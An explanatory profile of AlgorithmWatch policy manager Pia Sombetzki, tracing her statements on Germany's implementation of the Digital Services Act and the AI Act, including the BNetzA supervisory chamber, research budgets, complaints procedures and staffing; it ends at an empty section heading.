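# Pia Sombetzki: career and policy work at AlgorithmWatch

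## Education, career and role at AlgorithmWatch

Pia Sombetzki is a senior policy manager at AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich. She works on how Germany regulates software that makes decisions about people. She writes statements on draft laws, proposes rules missing from them, and has given evidence to the Bundestag, the German parliament.

An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes decisions about people or prepares such decisions for an official or a manager. It need not use machine learning; a fixed formula that flags benefit claims for inspection qualifies, as does a neural network that compares faces.

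The AI Act is the EU's law on AI systems, in force since 1 August 2024. *The AI Act in Germany* (Monsees and Fuß, 2026) describes it as a uniform legal framework for developing, marketing and using AI. The Act bans a few practices and attaches extra duties to "high-risk" systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as policing, migration and hiring. Sombetzki's written evidence to the Bundestag, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (2026), points out that most of the Act's provisions deal with technical matters and bind the developers of AI systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on the duties of online platforms and search engines.

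Both laws leave much of their enforcement to the member states. In Germany, the central authority for both is now the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA), which already regulated electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways.

### AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch is a non-governmental, non-profit organisation that wants algorithms and AI to strengthen, not weaken, justice, human rights, democracy and sustainability. According to its own early account, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig started it as an initiative. It became a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status, so it has shareholders. In a later press release, AlgorithmWatch dated its founding to 2017 and announced that Christina Elmer, a professor of digital journalism in Dortmund, was joining Matzat and Spielkamp as a shareholder. Spielkamp is still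 the executive director.

AlgorithmWatch calls its method evidence-based advocacy. According to its *Our Approach*, staff first produce scientific studies, journalistic investigations and policy analysis, then use them to develop recommendations, which they promote to lawmakers and the public. Sombetzki's statements follow this method. When she told the Bundestag in March 2026 that Germany needed a public register of the AI systems its authorities use, she could point to a finished technical concept that AlgorithmWatch had drawn up with partners from universities and public administration. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a statement on new police powers from early April, relies on an expert report that AlgorithmWatch had commissioned on whether the police could match faces against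 the internet without building a database.

AlgorithmWatch divides its work into three areas. The first is fundamental rights where algorithms affect decisions at work, in education, in policing or in social benefits. The second is public debate, including social media feeds, chatbots and deepfakes. The third covers corporate power, working conditions in the AI supply chain and the environmental impact of AI. Most of what Sombetzki has signed falls under fundamental rights.

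### Education and earlier posts

Public information about Sombetzki's life before AlgorithmWatch comes from a single source, *Pia Sombetzki*, a profile in the business directory The Org. It lists a master's degree in sociocultural studies from the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, research at Berkeley as a visiting student, and a semester abroad at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul.

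Sombetzki was previously a project manager at the Schwarzkopf-Stiftung Junges Europa, a foundation that works with young people on European politics, and a project assistant at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, a research institute in Berlin. The Org also lists positions at Human Rights Watch, the Freie Universität Berlin and European Alternatives, a civil society organisation that campaigns across borders, but gives no titles or duties for them. None of these earlier posts has dates, so it is unknown what order they came in or whether any overlapped with her studies.

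According to the directory, she started at AlgorithmWatch in July 2022. In 2024 she took part in a training programme for think-tank staff with one to five years of professional experience, which gives that date some indirect support. Her degree and earlier jobs are plausible and fit her current work, but they have only one source.

### Title and portfolio

Sombetzki joined AlgorithmWatch as Policy & Advocacy Manager and still had that title at a Berlin conference in May 2024. The current staff list in AlgorithmWatch's *Media resources* lists her as "Senior Policy Managerin", the German feminine form. The Org shows the newer title as a heading and the older one in the text beneath it. Her title therefore changed after May 2024, but AlgorithmWatch has not published the date.

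The addition of "senior" to Sombetzki's title looks like a promotion, but AlgorithmWatch seems to have dropped "advocacy" from its policy titles generally. Her colleague Clara Helming's title also changed, from "Senior Advocacy & Policy Manager" on her AlgorithmWatch profile to "Senior Policy Manager" on the staff list.

According to her profile at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a Berlin think tank, Sombetzki works on automated decision-making (ADM) systems in the workplace, in the public sector and on social networks, developing and promoting proposals to address the problems they can cause. Her speaker page on the conference platform Eventyay has a shorter description, which lists her field as the regulation of ADM systems in Germany.

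The shorter description is more useful because colleagues also cover nearly every topic on the longer list. Helming covers ADM in the workplace and in the public sphere. According to their AlgorithmWatch profiles, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, the head of policy, works on algorithmic decisions in the public sector and the sustainability of AI; Nikolett Aszódi works on the public sector and EU-wide regulation, "especially the AI Act"; and Eva Lejla Podgoršek worked on EU platform regulation, above all the DSA.

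Podgoršek and Aszódi followed the two big European laws in Brussels, while Sombetzki worked on both at the national level in Germany. Her work became more central after the EU finished negotiating the AI Act. The main decisions were made in Brussels during the negotiations, but once the Act was in force, Germany had to decide which authority would enforce it, with what powers and with how much independence. Sombetzki was responsible for AlgorithmWatch's work on those questions.

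The team around her also appears to have become smaller, judging by the staff list. Neither Podgoršek nor Aszódi is currently listed, and Helming is on leave. Angela Müller, who led the policy team for four years, now sits on the executive board and runs the Swiss office, according to her AlgorithmWatch profile. Estelle Pannatier, a policy manager, works for the Swiss organisation. That leaves Vieth-Ditlmann and Sombetzki as the only people in Berlin with "policy" in their titles who are not on leave. They co-wrote the April 2026 statement on police powers.

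### Conferences and fellowships

Sombetzki's best-documented work is a 2024 statement for lawmakers on Germany's platform law and her appearance before a Bundestag committee on 23 March 2026. Outside parliament, her public record is mainly one fellowship and two conference sessions.

The fellowship was at the Think Tank School, a training programme for early-career staff of think tanks and policy-oriented research institutes. DGAP's *Think Tank School* lists her project, "How to get the implementation of the AI Act right?", among the 18 in the 2024 cohort. The course ran from 14 May to 7 November 2024 in Berlin, Brussels and online, according to the call for applications, DGAP's *Think Tank School 2024* (2024). DGAP ran it with the Mercator Institute for China Studies, with funding from the Stiftung Mercator and the Robert Bosch Stiftung. Applicants had to describe a policy problem in 300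 words, name the people they wanted to interview or shadow, and provide a letter of support from their employer. Participants alternated between training modules and work on their projects.

The AI Act entered into force about halfway through the course. In her project description, she called the Act "a humble step forward" in protecting fundamental rights and argued that its worth would depend on enforcement. The EU would develop the compliance standards, but national governments could still strengthen some of the law's weak provisions. She singled out the difficulty of building an oversight system with a real role for data protection agencies and equality bodies.

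DGAP lists no publication by her from the project, so it is hard to say what came of the six months. In her evidence to the Bundestag in March 2026, she again argued that the AI Act's value depends on how well Germany enforces it and, where possible, extends it. Her first recommendation was that data protection authorities should supervise the state's most sensitive uses of AI.

Two weeks into the course, she appeared at re:publica, an annual conference on digital society, which ran from 27 to 29 May 2024 at the STATION venue in Berlin. She shared the stage with Likhita Banerji, head of the Algorithmic Accountability Lab at Amnesty Tech, and Naomi Appelman. re:publica's *Naomi Appelman* describes Appelman as a co-founder of the Racism and Technology Center and a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and lists the session as part of the conference's digital policy forum.

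In *From discrimination to disinformation*, Sombetzki, Banerji and Appelman considered how outsiders can find out what harm an AI system does. Their programme text compares testing the system, talking to the people it affects, and journalistic investigation. Access to information is "always cumbersome" with all three, but they argued for persisting because politicians and the public can decide in the common interest only on the basis of what they know. The same reasoning supports the compulsory public register that Sombetzki later asked the Bundestag to create, which would at least let journalists and researchers see which systems exist before they start looking for harm.

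Her other session was about Bündnis F5 and took place at Wikimania, the Wikimedia movement's yearly gathering. Bündnis F5 is an alliance of five German digital rights groups: Wikimedia Germany, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, AlgorithmWatch, the German section of Reporters Without Borders, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights). Together they argue for a digital policy that puts the common good and civil rights first. According to the undated Eventyay entry, the session came three years after the groups joined forces. The speakers wanted to share practical lessons from the alliance and hear from people attempting something similar in other countries.

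The five groups do different work, from running an encyclopaedia to defending press freedom, and a joint position carries more weight with a ministry than five separate letters. They also had personal ties. For example, Spielkamp served on the governing board of Reporters Without Borders in Germany, according to the early account of AlgorithmWatch's founders.

### The harms she writes about

Discrimination is the harm that comes up most often. It appears in Sombetzki's DGAP profile, alongside damage to public debate on social platforms. Discrimination by biased welfare algorithms came up again at re:publica, along with disinformation that people spread with generative AI.

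The main concern of the April 2026 statement is surveillance. The draft laws would have let the police, and in some cases the migration office, compare a person's face or voice with material from the open internet. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann object that such a search affects everyone whose picture or recording is online, whether or not they are suspects. It could include photos from demonstrations, Pride events, union rallies and church services. They expect people to feel intimidated, because nobody can know whether, when or how an authority will analyse an old photograph or podcast. This harm does not depend on errors, since a system that recognised every face correctly would intimidate people at least as much as an inaccurate one.

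In her evidence to the Bundestag, Sombetzki also describes a less obvious harm, secrecy. She argues that people who have no information about the systems an authority uses cannot check whether those systems affect their fundamental rights, and so cannot defend those rights. Her list of what authorities should publish also includes the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of their AI systems.

Her themes do not include risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither the April 2026 statement nor the descriptions of her DGAP project and re:publica session discuss models that escape human control or help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. The opening recommendations in her Bundestag evidence cover supervision of the state's own AI, the register, an advisory board, a complaints system and public education. Her remark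 about disinformation from generative AI comes closest, but it concerns what people do with a model that works as intended.

This probably has more to do with her job than with any judgment about those risks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a German implementing law has little to settle about them. AlgorithmWatch's priorities also fit this explanation. Where *Our Approach* mentions chatbots and generative AI, it criticizes unreliable information and deepfakes, and its concern about the companies behind the technology is how much power a few of them hold. Sombetzki writes about systems that employers, platforms or public authorities already use on people or are seeking permission to use.

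## The German law on online platforms, 2023 to 2024

The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds online services directly, without national laws to restate their duties. Germany had to decide who would enforce those duties. The European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. For the rest, every member state had to name a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that takes complaints from users, certifies researchers who want platform data and works with its counterparts in other countries.

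Germany also had to set fines and repeal older national rules, most importantly the bulk of the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which regulated social networks. The digital ministry (BMDV, 2023) drafted a law in July 2023, and AlgorithmWatch commented on it that August. The government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (Bundesregierung, 2024), to the Bundestag on 15 January 2024. The bill made the network regulator BNetzA the coordinator and gave smaller roles to the federal child protection agency, the media regulators of the states and the federal data protection commissioner. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) would receive reports of suspected crimes.

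The Bundestag's digital committee heard experts on 21 February, four days after the EU's deadline. Parliament passed the law on 21 March, according to a same-day press release from the digital industry association Bitkom (2024). The official text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (2024), appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 13 May. Its main part is the Digital Services Law (Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, or DDG).

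### Who wrote and who spoke

AlgorithmWatch's written evidence, *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschuss für Digitales am 21. Februar 2024* (Sombetzki, 2024), is dated 16 February and names Sombetzki, then Policy & Advocacy Manager, as its only author. But the Bundestag's file carries the name of Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's executive director, who spoke at the hearing. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024), the verbatim minutes, lists him among nine experts but not her. The Left party's group had proposed him, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen*.

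Sombetzki therefore made the written arguments on AlgorithmWatch's behalf, and Spielkamp made the spoken ones, which mostly overlap with hers. He added examples and cost figures. He also backed a demand missing from her text, that platforms should still have to name someone in Germany who can accept court papers.

Sombetzki began by saying that the bill already took up central points that AlgorithmWatch and much of civil society had raised. BNetzA would be both supervisor and central complaints office, which ended a debate about splitting the work with the Federal Office of Justice. The coordinator would have an advisory council, with eight of its 16 seats for civil society and none for individual companies. The DDG kept all of this. Four of the other seats go to researchers and four to business associations. Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel welcomed this arrangement at the hearing because the regulated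 industry would still have a voice.

### Complaints

The committee had asked how to make the complaints procedure simple and accessible. Sombetzki replied that the law should set criteria and indicators for it, so that anyone could later measure how well BNetzA was doing. In particular, she wanted deadlines for processing and answering complaints. She also said that people should know how to reach the coordinator while it examined their case, and that researchers should be able to check the status of an application for data. Spielkamp told the hearing that criteria were needed because the bill planned an evaluation of the law, which would be impossible without something to measure.

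Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv asked for a less specific change. She wanted a new third paragraph in section 20 to require a user-friendly complaints system, with the details left to the explanatory notes. Dehmel thought the bill's existing wording was sufficient. She was wary of fixing the system's design in law because it would have to be tested in practice and adapted as the technology changed.

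The governing parties settled on a version close to Ehrig's. Their amendment of 18 March, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen der SPD, BÜNDNIS 90/Die Grünen und FDP* (2024), added a third paragraph to section 20. It requires an easily accessible, user-friendly system for filing sufficiently precise and reasoned complaints. The amendment's reasons mention plain language, regular progress updates and a transparent account of decisions.

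Section 20 sets no deadline for answering a complaint and contains no indicators. Its only rule on speed is that BNetzA must tell the complainant without delay if another authority turns out to be responsible. The coordinator's annual report has to state how many complaints came in and what action followed, but those figures would not show how long people had waited.

### The research budget

The bill set aside 300,000 euros a year for research at BNetzA, less than a third of the million it planned for software and licences. Sombetzki asked for at least 3 million. She based this on the design of the DSA, which makes companies report on the risks their services create and gives researchers a right to data so that they can check those reports. She thought the EU had recognised that civil society, researchers, journalists and whistleblowers, not only regulators, had exposed much of the harm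 in the past.

She did not show how she arrived at 3 million. According to Spielkamp's figures, an AlgorithmWatch study of how Instagram ranks posts had cost about 80,000 euros, and a publicly funded project on YouTube and TikTok, shared with partners, about 1.2 million. The planned budget would have paid for three studies like the Instagram one, or a quarter of the YouTube and TikTok project. AlgorithmWatch had its own interest here, since it does this kind of research and had filed its first request for platform data on the day the DSA took full effect.

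Under Section 14 of the DDG, adequate funding for the coordinator includes a research budget, but the law sets no amount. The amount therefore depends on the federal budget, and neither figure became law. The coalition added that BNetzA may use the money especially for cooperation with research institutions, which it expected would make the budget go further. In its reasons, the coalition referred to the definition of "research institutions" in EU copyright law, which covers universities and other bodies whose main purpose is research. AlgorithmWatch, which describes itself as a research and advocacy organisation, might not qualify.

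### The police forecast

Article 18 of the DSA applies to hosting services, meaning any company that stores content for its users. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must alert the authorities and pass on the relevant information. In Germany those reports go to the BKA. The earlier German reporting duty covered only social networks.

The BKA was handling about 6,000 cases a year and expected about 720,000 under the new rule. In its bill, the Bundesregierung attributed the increase to far more services having legal duties. Sombetzki reported that the BKA's posts for the work would rise from 44 to 450, adding 31.4 million euros in staff costs. BNetzA, which had to coordinate enforcement of the entire DSA, would get 70.6 new posts.

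She called this ratio impossible to follow and objected mainly to the forecast behind it. The bill, she wrote, did not relate the 720,000 cases to the number of hosting services in Germany or to the cases recorded so far. Without those comparisons, a reader can see that the number of services grows but not why reports would rise 120-fold. Given so much uncertainty, she found the BKA's staffing questionable.

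The bill's own cost estimates allowed a rough check. They put the number of hosting services at 2,540, which would mean about 280 reports a year from each. The average is crude, since a few large services would probably send most of the reports and some of those services are based abroad, but it is the kind of comparison she was asking for. The staffing figures are also odd because cases would grow 120-fold and posts only about tenfold, so each post would cover some 1,600 cases a year instead of roughly 140. Perhaps the BKA expected most of the new reports to need very little work.

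Spielkamp went further than Sombetzki and told the committee that the BKA's figures were massively exaggerated. He said that the number of cases passed to the BKA and to Europol, the EU's police agency, under the NetzDG had been in the low hundreds. That conflicts with the bill's figure of 6,000, which Sombetzki had accepted as the starting point. Spielkamp may have been counting something different, but the minutes don't include a source for his figure. Sombetzki's criticism is safer because it holds whichever baseline is right.

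She proposed defining the offences more narrowly. She assumed that the forecast was so high partly because Article 18 does not say clearly which crimes count. A company that is unsure whether it must report has good reason to report anyway. With a shorter, clearer list in the DDG, companies would send fewer reports, the BKA would need fewer people to read them, and the state could save money. But she mainly wanted to prevent companies from handing over user data in bulk, including data about people who had done nothing wrong.

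It is hard to say how much a list would have lowered the forecast. If most of the expected rise came from the larger number of services, as the bill suggested, even a precise list would have left a big increase. It is also doubtful that Germany could legally have narrowed Article 18 this way. Ralf Müller-Terpitz, a law professor at the University of Mannheim, told the committee that the DSA harmonises the rules fully and leaves national lawmakers very little room. He was advising against extending the article, but the same reasoning would apply to narrowing it.

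The coalition added no list, but it conceded in its amendment that Article 18 was very vague and said the EU should make it more precise at the next opportunity. In the meantime, the government must report to the Bundestag every year on the type and number of offences that reach the BKA, with the first report due by 30 June 2025. At the hearing, Svea Windwehr of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, AlgorithmWatch's partner in Bündnis F5, had asked for this kind of reporting.

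The coalition also wrote in its reasons that it expected reports mainly of sexual offences, killings, bodily harm and offences against personal freedom. It added that Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users, and that the BKA deletes a report if the suspicion proves unfounded. These passages may guide the authorities, but the list of expected offences is not part of the law, so a company deciding whether to report still has only the wording of the DSA to go by.

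### An independent agency

The committee asked whether BNetzA could be independent, given that it belongs to the economics ministry's area of responsibility, and whether a body with its own budget, like the federal data protection commissioner, would be better. Sombetzki did not want to reopen the choice of BNetzA immediately, because the DSA already applied and the new office had to work. But BNetzA was taking on many new tasks on top of its old ones, and in the medium term she wanted a separate "Digitale-Dienste-Agentur", a digital services agency that would build up expertise in one place and be independent in every respect.

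This was a common position among digital policy groups. Windwehr argued for a separate authority in the long run, as did the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines deutschen Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes* (2024). BNetzA's president, Klaus Müller, responded to the doubts by saying that the agency had allocated mobile phone frequencies without government instructions for years. He said it had also regulated energy without them since the previous autumn, following a European court ruling.

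The DDG left the coordinator inside BNetzA. Section 15 declares it completely independent but bans only instructions on the "fachlich" (roughly, professional or technical) side of its work. Parliament kept that word although Müller-Terpitz had warned that it is easily misunderstood. The coalition tightened the rules for the person in charge of the coordinator. That person must know the business models and the law of digital services, and may not run a digital company, sit on the board of one, or belong to a government or parliament.

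Sombetzki had also wanted the law to require regular evaluations of the coordinator's effect, resources and working methods. She noted that section 34 of the bill provided for an evaluation after five years. The next formal occasion to discuss a separate agency would therefore come in 2029.

### The advisory council

Sombetzki thought the council should help keep BNetzA independent, but that it could do so only if its advice had some effect. The bill did not say whether BNetzA had to respond to a recommendation. She gave the example of an expert report, commissioned by the council, that recommended changes to BNetzA's procedures. Under the bill, the council could then only summon the head of the coordinator's office to a meeting.

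Few at the hearing defended the bill on this point. Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research called the council a somewhat toothless tiger, and Spielkamp repeated the phrase. Ehrig accepted that parliament probably could not make the advice binding. She proposed requiring BNetzA to at least engage with it and give reasons for ignoring it. This would meet Sombetzki's concern without letting the council give orders to an independent regulator.

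Parliament also gave the council the right to demand information about the work of BNetzA and the other responsible authorities beyond what is in the annual report. The council now advises those other authorities too, publishes its recommendations and expert reports, and no longer needs a ministry's approval for its rules of procedure. The authorities will usually give their information orally in meetings, which the coalition said would limit their workload. Section 21 still does not oblige BNetzA to answer a recommendation, and the coalition did not explain why in its stated reasons. In Sombetzki's example, the council could now publish the report and ask what BNetzA had done about it, but BNetzA could still change nothing and give no reason.

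She nevertheless modelled the AI council she proposed in 2026 on the DDG's council. The Bundestag had elected AlgorithmWatch's Spielkamp to the DDG's council, where he served from 2024 to 2026, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders*. His membership does not show whether BNetzA follows the council's advice, but the annual reports that the council must submit to the Bundestag might.

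## Who supervises AI in Germany: her evidence to the Bundestag

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it. Germany missed the deadline. The federal digital ministry finished its draft of the AI implementation law (KI-MIG) on 11 September. The states and associations could comment from 12 September to 10 October, according to slides by the Bundesnetzagentur (2025). Sombetzki's comment is dated 9 October.

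The Act's bans on certain AI practices had applied since February 2025, but Sombetzki pointed out that they could have little effect while Germany still had no authority that could take people's complaints.

The cabinet adopted its bill on 11 February 2026, according to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), published the same day. On 20 March, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the Bundestag about a Munich founder whose first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the United States was faster (*Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The digital committee held its hearing three days later.

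The committee had invited ten experts. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) shows that the Left party's group proposed Sombetzki. The other groups proposed six people from research, industry and consumer protection. The committee itself invited the heads of three federal agencies, including Klaus Müller of BNetzA and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI).

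Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) announced that the Bundestag would hold its final vote on the evening of 11 June. Ute Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, let the law pass in July and that an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 28 July, and it took effect the next day, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

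The duties for high-risk systems were due to start days later, in August 2026, but that date was uncertain at the time of the hearing. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI companies' association, noted in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that the EU might still change it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments then under negotiation.

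### The chamber inside BNetzA

A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems in use comply with the AI Act. Under the KI-MIG, BNetzA does this for every system not assigned to another authority, such as the financial regulator BaFin for banks and insurers. Sombetzki welcomed having one central, coordinating contact. Her main objection concerned the systems the state uses on people in the most sensitive areas.

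Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, data protection authorities, or another authority designated under the same conditions, are to supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, asylum and border control, the courts and democratic processes such as elections. Sombetzki argued that Germany should take this to mean that independence and knowledge of fundamental rights are especially important in these areas. The bill instead gave the task to an Independent Market Surveillance Chamber (UKIM) inside BNetzA, made up of BNetzA's president, as chair, and its two vice-presidents.

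Under the bill, the chamber would be completely independent and take no instructions. Sombetzki replied that the bill did not explain how to guarantee this. BNetzA's advisory council suggests candidates for the three posts, but the federal government makes the final decision. The government would therefore choose the people who supervise AI in its own police forces and migration office. The Bundestag, by contrast, elects the data protection commissioner, who heads a supreme federal authority and is bound only by the law. The commissioner also has her own section in the federal budget, while the chamber would use BNetzA's staff and money.

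Her other argument was about expertise. The data protection commissioner must by law have qualifications and experience in protecting personal data, but the bill required nothing comparable of the chamber's members. BNetzA's president and vice-presidents divide the agency's work by subject, and one vice-president is responsible only for energy. Since the chamber decides by simple majority, that vice-president's vote on a face recognition system would count as much as any other member's. Sombetzki contrasted the bill with the DDG, which requires the head of the platform coordinator to have relevant expertise.

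Her point about appointments is a good reason to prefer the commissioner, but it does not make the chamber unlawful, because the conditions in Article 74(8) come from the EU's directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice, which allows governments to appoint supervisors. The points about budget and expertise are harder to answer.

Jonas Botta, a legal scholar proposed by the Greens, argued in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that the chamber as planned violated EU law and that the data protection authorities should do the job. He questioned whether the chamber is an authority at all, since it would consist of BNetzA's leadership and use BNetzA's staff and funds, which makes it look more like a department. Even if it is an authority, Article 74(8) may not allow a country to create one for the purpose,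 because the German wording seems to presuppose an existing body. He conceded that other language versions leave more room. But a new body would still have to meet the directive's conditions, and he found that the chamber failed two of them because no rule ensured that its members knew data protection law and it had no budget of its own.

Botta had co-written an AlgorithmWatch policy paper on the AI register, so he was not a complete outsider. But anyone can check his reasoning against the text of the Act and the directive. It also covers the option of naming another authority under the same conditions, which Sombetzki's statement hardly discusses.

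It is not entirely clear how much she wanted to change. Her opening recommendation relied on the data protection authorities, but her detailed section asked only that the law spell out how the supervisors' independence would work and how they could draw on those authorities' expertise. A reformed chamber with a duty to consult might have satisfied the detailed request but not the opening recommendation.

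### The argument for central supervision

Kilian made the best case for BNetzA. He wrote that companies almost always offer AI systems across state borders, so separate state authorities could make conflicting demands about the same product. A large federal agency can also pay specialists better and offer them more interesting work, and BNetzA can use the same expertise to enforce the several digital laws it is responsible for.

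Bitkom similarly warned of a patchwork of 16 state regimes and of German authorities interpreting the Act more strictly than those elsewhere in the EU (Marvin Pawelczyk, 2026, *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*). In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Lajla Fetic of the non-profit appliedAI Institute expected that more than a hundred German authorities would supervise AI, while Spain and Poland had each named one.

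Kilian also defended the chamber itself. He agreed that police forces and border agencies may have a strong interest in using AI without checks, but he thought a chamber modelled on the ruling chambers that BNetzA already uses to decide regulatory cases could provide independence without the expense of a new authority.

The argument about fragmentation is convincing for products sold nationwide but weaker for the chamber, which supervises only federal bodies. The ministry draft had extended the chamber's powers to state authorities, which Botta considered unconstitutional, and the government removed this from the bill. State police forces, which do most of Germany's policing, now come under whichever authority their state chooses. At the federal level, the choice was between BNetzA and the BfDI, and because each is a single authority, neither would have fragmented supervision. BNetzA's remaining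 advantage is that one agency would interpret the Act's technical rules for both companies and the federal government.

In the bill, the government also justified passing over the data protection authorities by saying that they focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. The BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) rejects this as a problematic generalisation. Specht-Riemenschneider noted that the AI Act takes the independence of data protection authorities as its standard for sensitive uses. But she asked for binding rules on cooperation rather than for the task itself. Under these rules, data protection authorities would issue guidelines that market surveillance authorities must follow and would take part in complex cases. Sombetzki was asking Parliament to give the commissioner's office a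 bigger role than the commissioner had requested.

Müller's position was unusual in another way. As BNetzA's president, he would chair the chamber whose design the committee was discussing.

Parliament kept the chamber, and under section 4 of the law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, it still has the same three members, who decide by simple majority. The section neither requires expertise nor provides a separate budget. BNetzA employees answer only to the chamber's members while working for it, which gives the chamber some protection from the rest of the agency. The chamber must also report to the Bundestag every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. Fetic had wanted the law to require that the report cover violations and that committees hold hearings on it, but the law requires neither.

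The chamber is also not allowed to review whether an individual order to use remote biometric identification met the AI Act's conditions. Data protection authorities take part in its work only when a case involves their own responsibilities, and the law includes none of the binding procedures that Specht-Riemenschneider proposed.

BNetzA can be much less independent outside the chamber, as a provision on tax shows. If BNetzA suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the rules, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree by BNetzA's deadline, the ministry takes over the case. Sombetzki does not discuss this rule in her statement, although the rule is a clearer example of the government supervising itself than anything in the chamber's design.

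### Staff

Much of Sombetzki's March statement repeats her October comment word for word, but she moved the section on the chamber to the front. She also named the data protection authorities in her first recommendation, where in October she had asked only for independent and competent supervision. She responded to the government's changes as well, some of which she thought had made the text worse.

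The biggest was the cut in staff. In October, Sombetzki had complained that the ministry draft contained no breakdown of costs, so associations could not judge whether BNetzA would have enough money. The cabinet's bill included one, and when she compared it with a version from August 2025, she found that the posts for specialist work had fallen from 99.7 to 33.2 and their yearly staff costs from 9.79 million to 3.678 million euros.

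Miika Blinn of the consumer federation vzbv gave higher totals in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026) but found the same two-thirds cut, from 129 posts to 43. His figures include administrative and other shared functions, which account for 9.8 of the 43 posts according to Kilian's breakdown.

Some of the cut may reflect BNetzA's reduced duties. Between the ministry draft and the bill, it lost the supervision of sensitive AI in state authorities and a fallback role in approving the bodies that test AI systems before sale. But it kept its main job, so these changes probably do not explain a cut of two-thirds.

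Industry was also worried about staffing. Kilian pointed out that Spain's AI agency had about 55 employees for a somewhat narrower set of tasks and a much smaller AI industry. He wanted BNetzA's staff to grow with demand, without a new budget negotiation each time. Companies want a well-staffed regulator because they need quick answers and approvals, so the agreement with Sombetzki is more persuasive than complaints from civil society alone would be.

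The law does not set the number of posts, which leaves that decision to the federal budget. The government must review the new supervisory structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. The second review must consider whether the authorities think they have enough money, technology and staff.

### Complaints and explanations

Article 85 of the AI Act gives people the right to complain to a market surveillance authority about violations. The ministry draft had promised an easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly complaints system, and Sombetzki had praised that promise in October. By March the government had deleted the wording. According to Blinn, the bill referred only to the federal rules on accessible information technology, which help people with disabilities but do not otherwise make a form easy to use. Sombetzki and Blinn both asked for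 the old wording to be restored.

Section 8 of the law again requires a system that is easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly. This is the clearest match between the final text and a change Sombetzki requested in March, though Blinn had asked for the same change and supplied draft wording.

She was less successful with her request for a single contact for complainants. Because so many authorities supervise AI, BNetzA will pass many complaints on. Sombetzki wanted it to remain available to the complainant throughout, as the DDG requires for complaints about platforms. Blinn proposed keeping all communication on BNetzA's portal, so that people would not have to deal with another office by letter or fax. The law requires BNetzA only to tell complainants which authority now has their case. Under a rule added in the March bill, the other authorities must send BNetzA copies of the complaints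 they receive and handle themselves. This lets BNetzA keep an overview, but complainants may still have to chase another office for an answer.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision about them relies on high-risk AI. Sombetzki doubted that many would use it, because people can hardly tell when AI played a part in a decision. She wanted BNetzA to offer practical help and information campaigns, and in March she added that it should make explanations possible. The law does not give BNetzA that task. The agency's information and training duties mainly serve companies and authorities that must comply with the Act.

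The law sets fines of up to 50,000 euros for operators who fail to provide an explanation. The fines apply to high-risk systems in biometrics, education, employment and essential services such as credit, but not to those in policing, migration or justice. Section 17 exempts public authorities from all fines under the AI Act, so a benefits office, unlike an employer, can refuse to explain an AI-assisted rejection without risking a fine.

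Sombetzki did not discuss the exemption of authorities from fines, but other witnesses disagreed about it. Botta considered it illegal because he read the Act as letting member states decide how to fine authorities, but not whether to fine them. Fetic supported it, arguing that the threat of fines could discourage authorities from trying useful AI. She wanted intensive advice and training to accompany it.

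### Equality bodies

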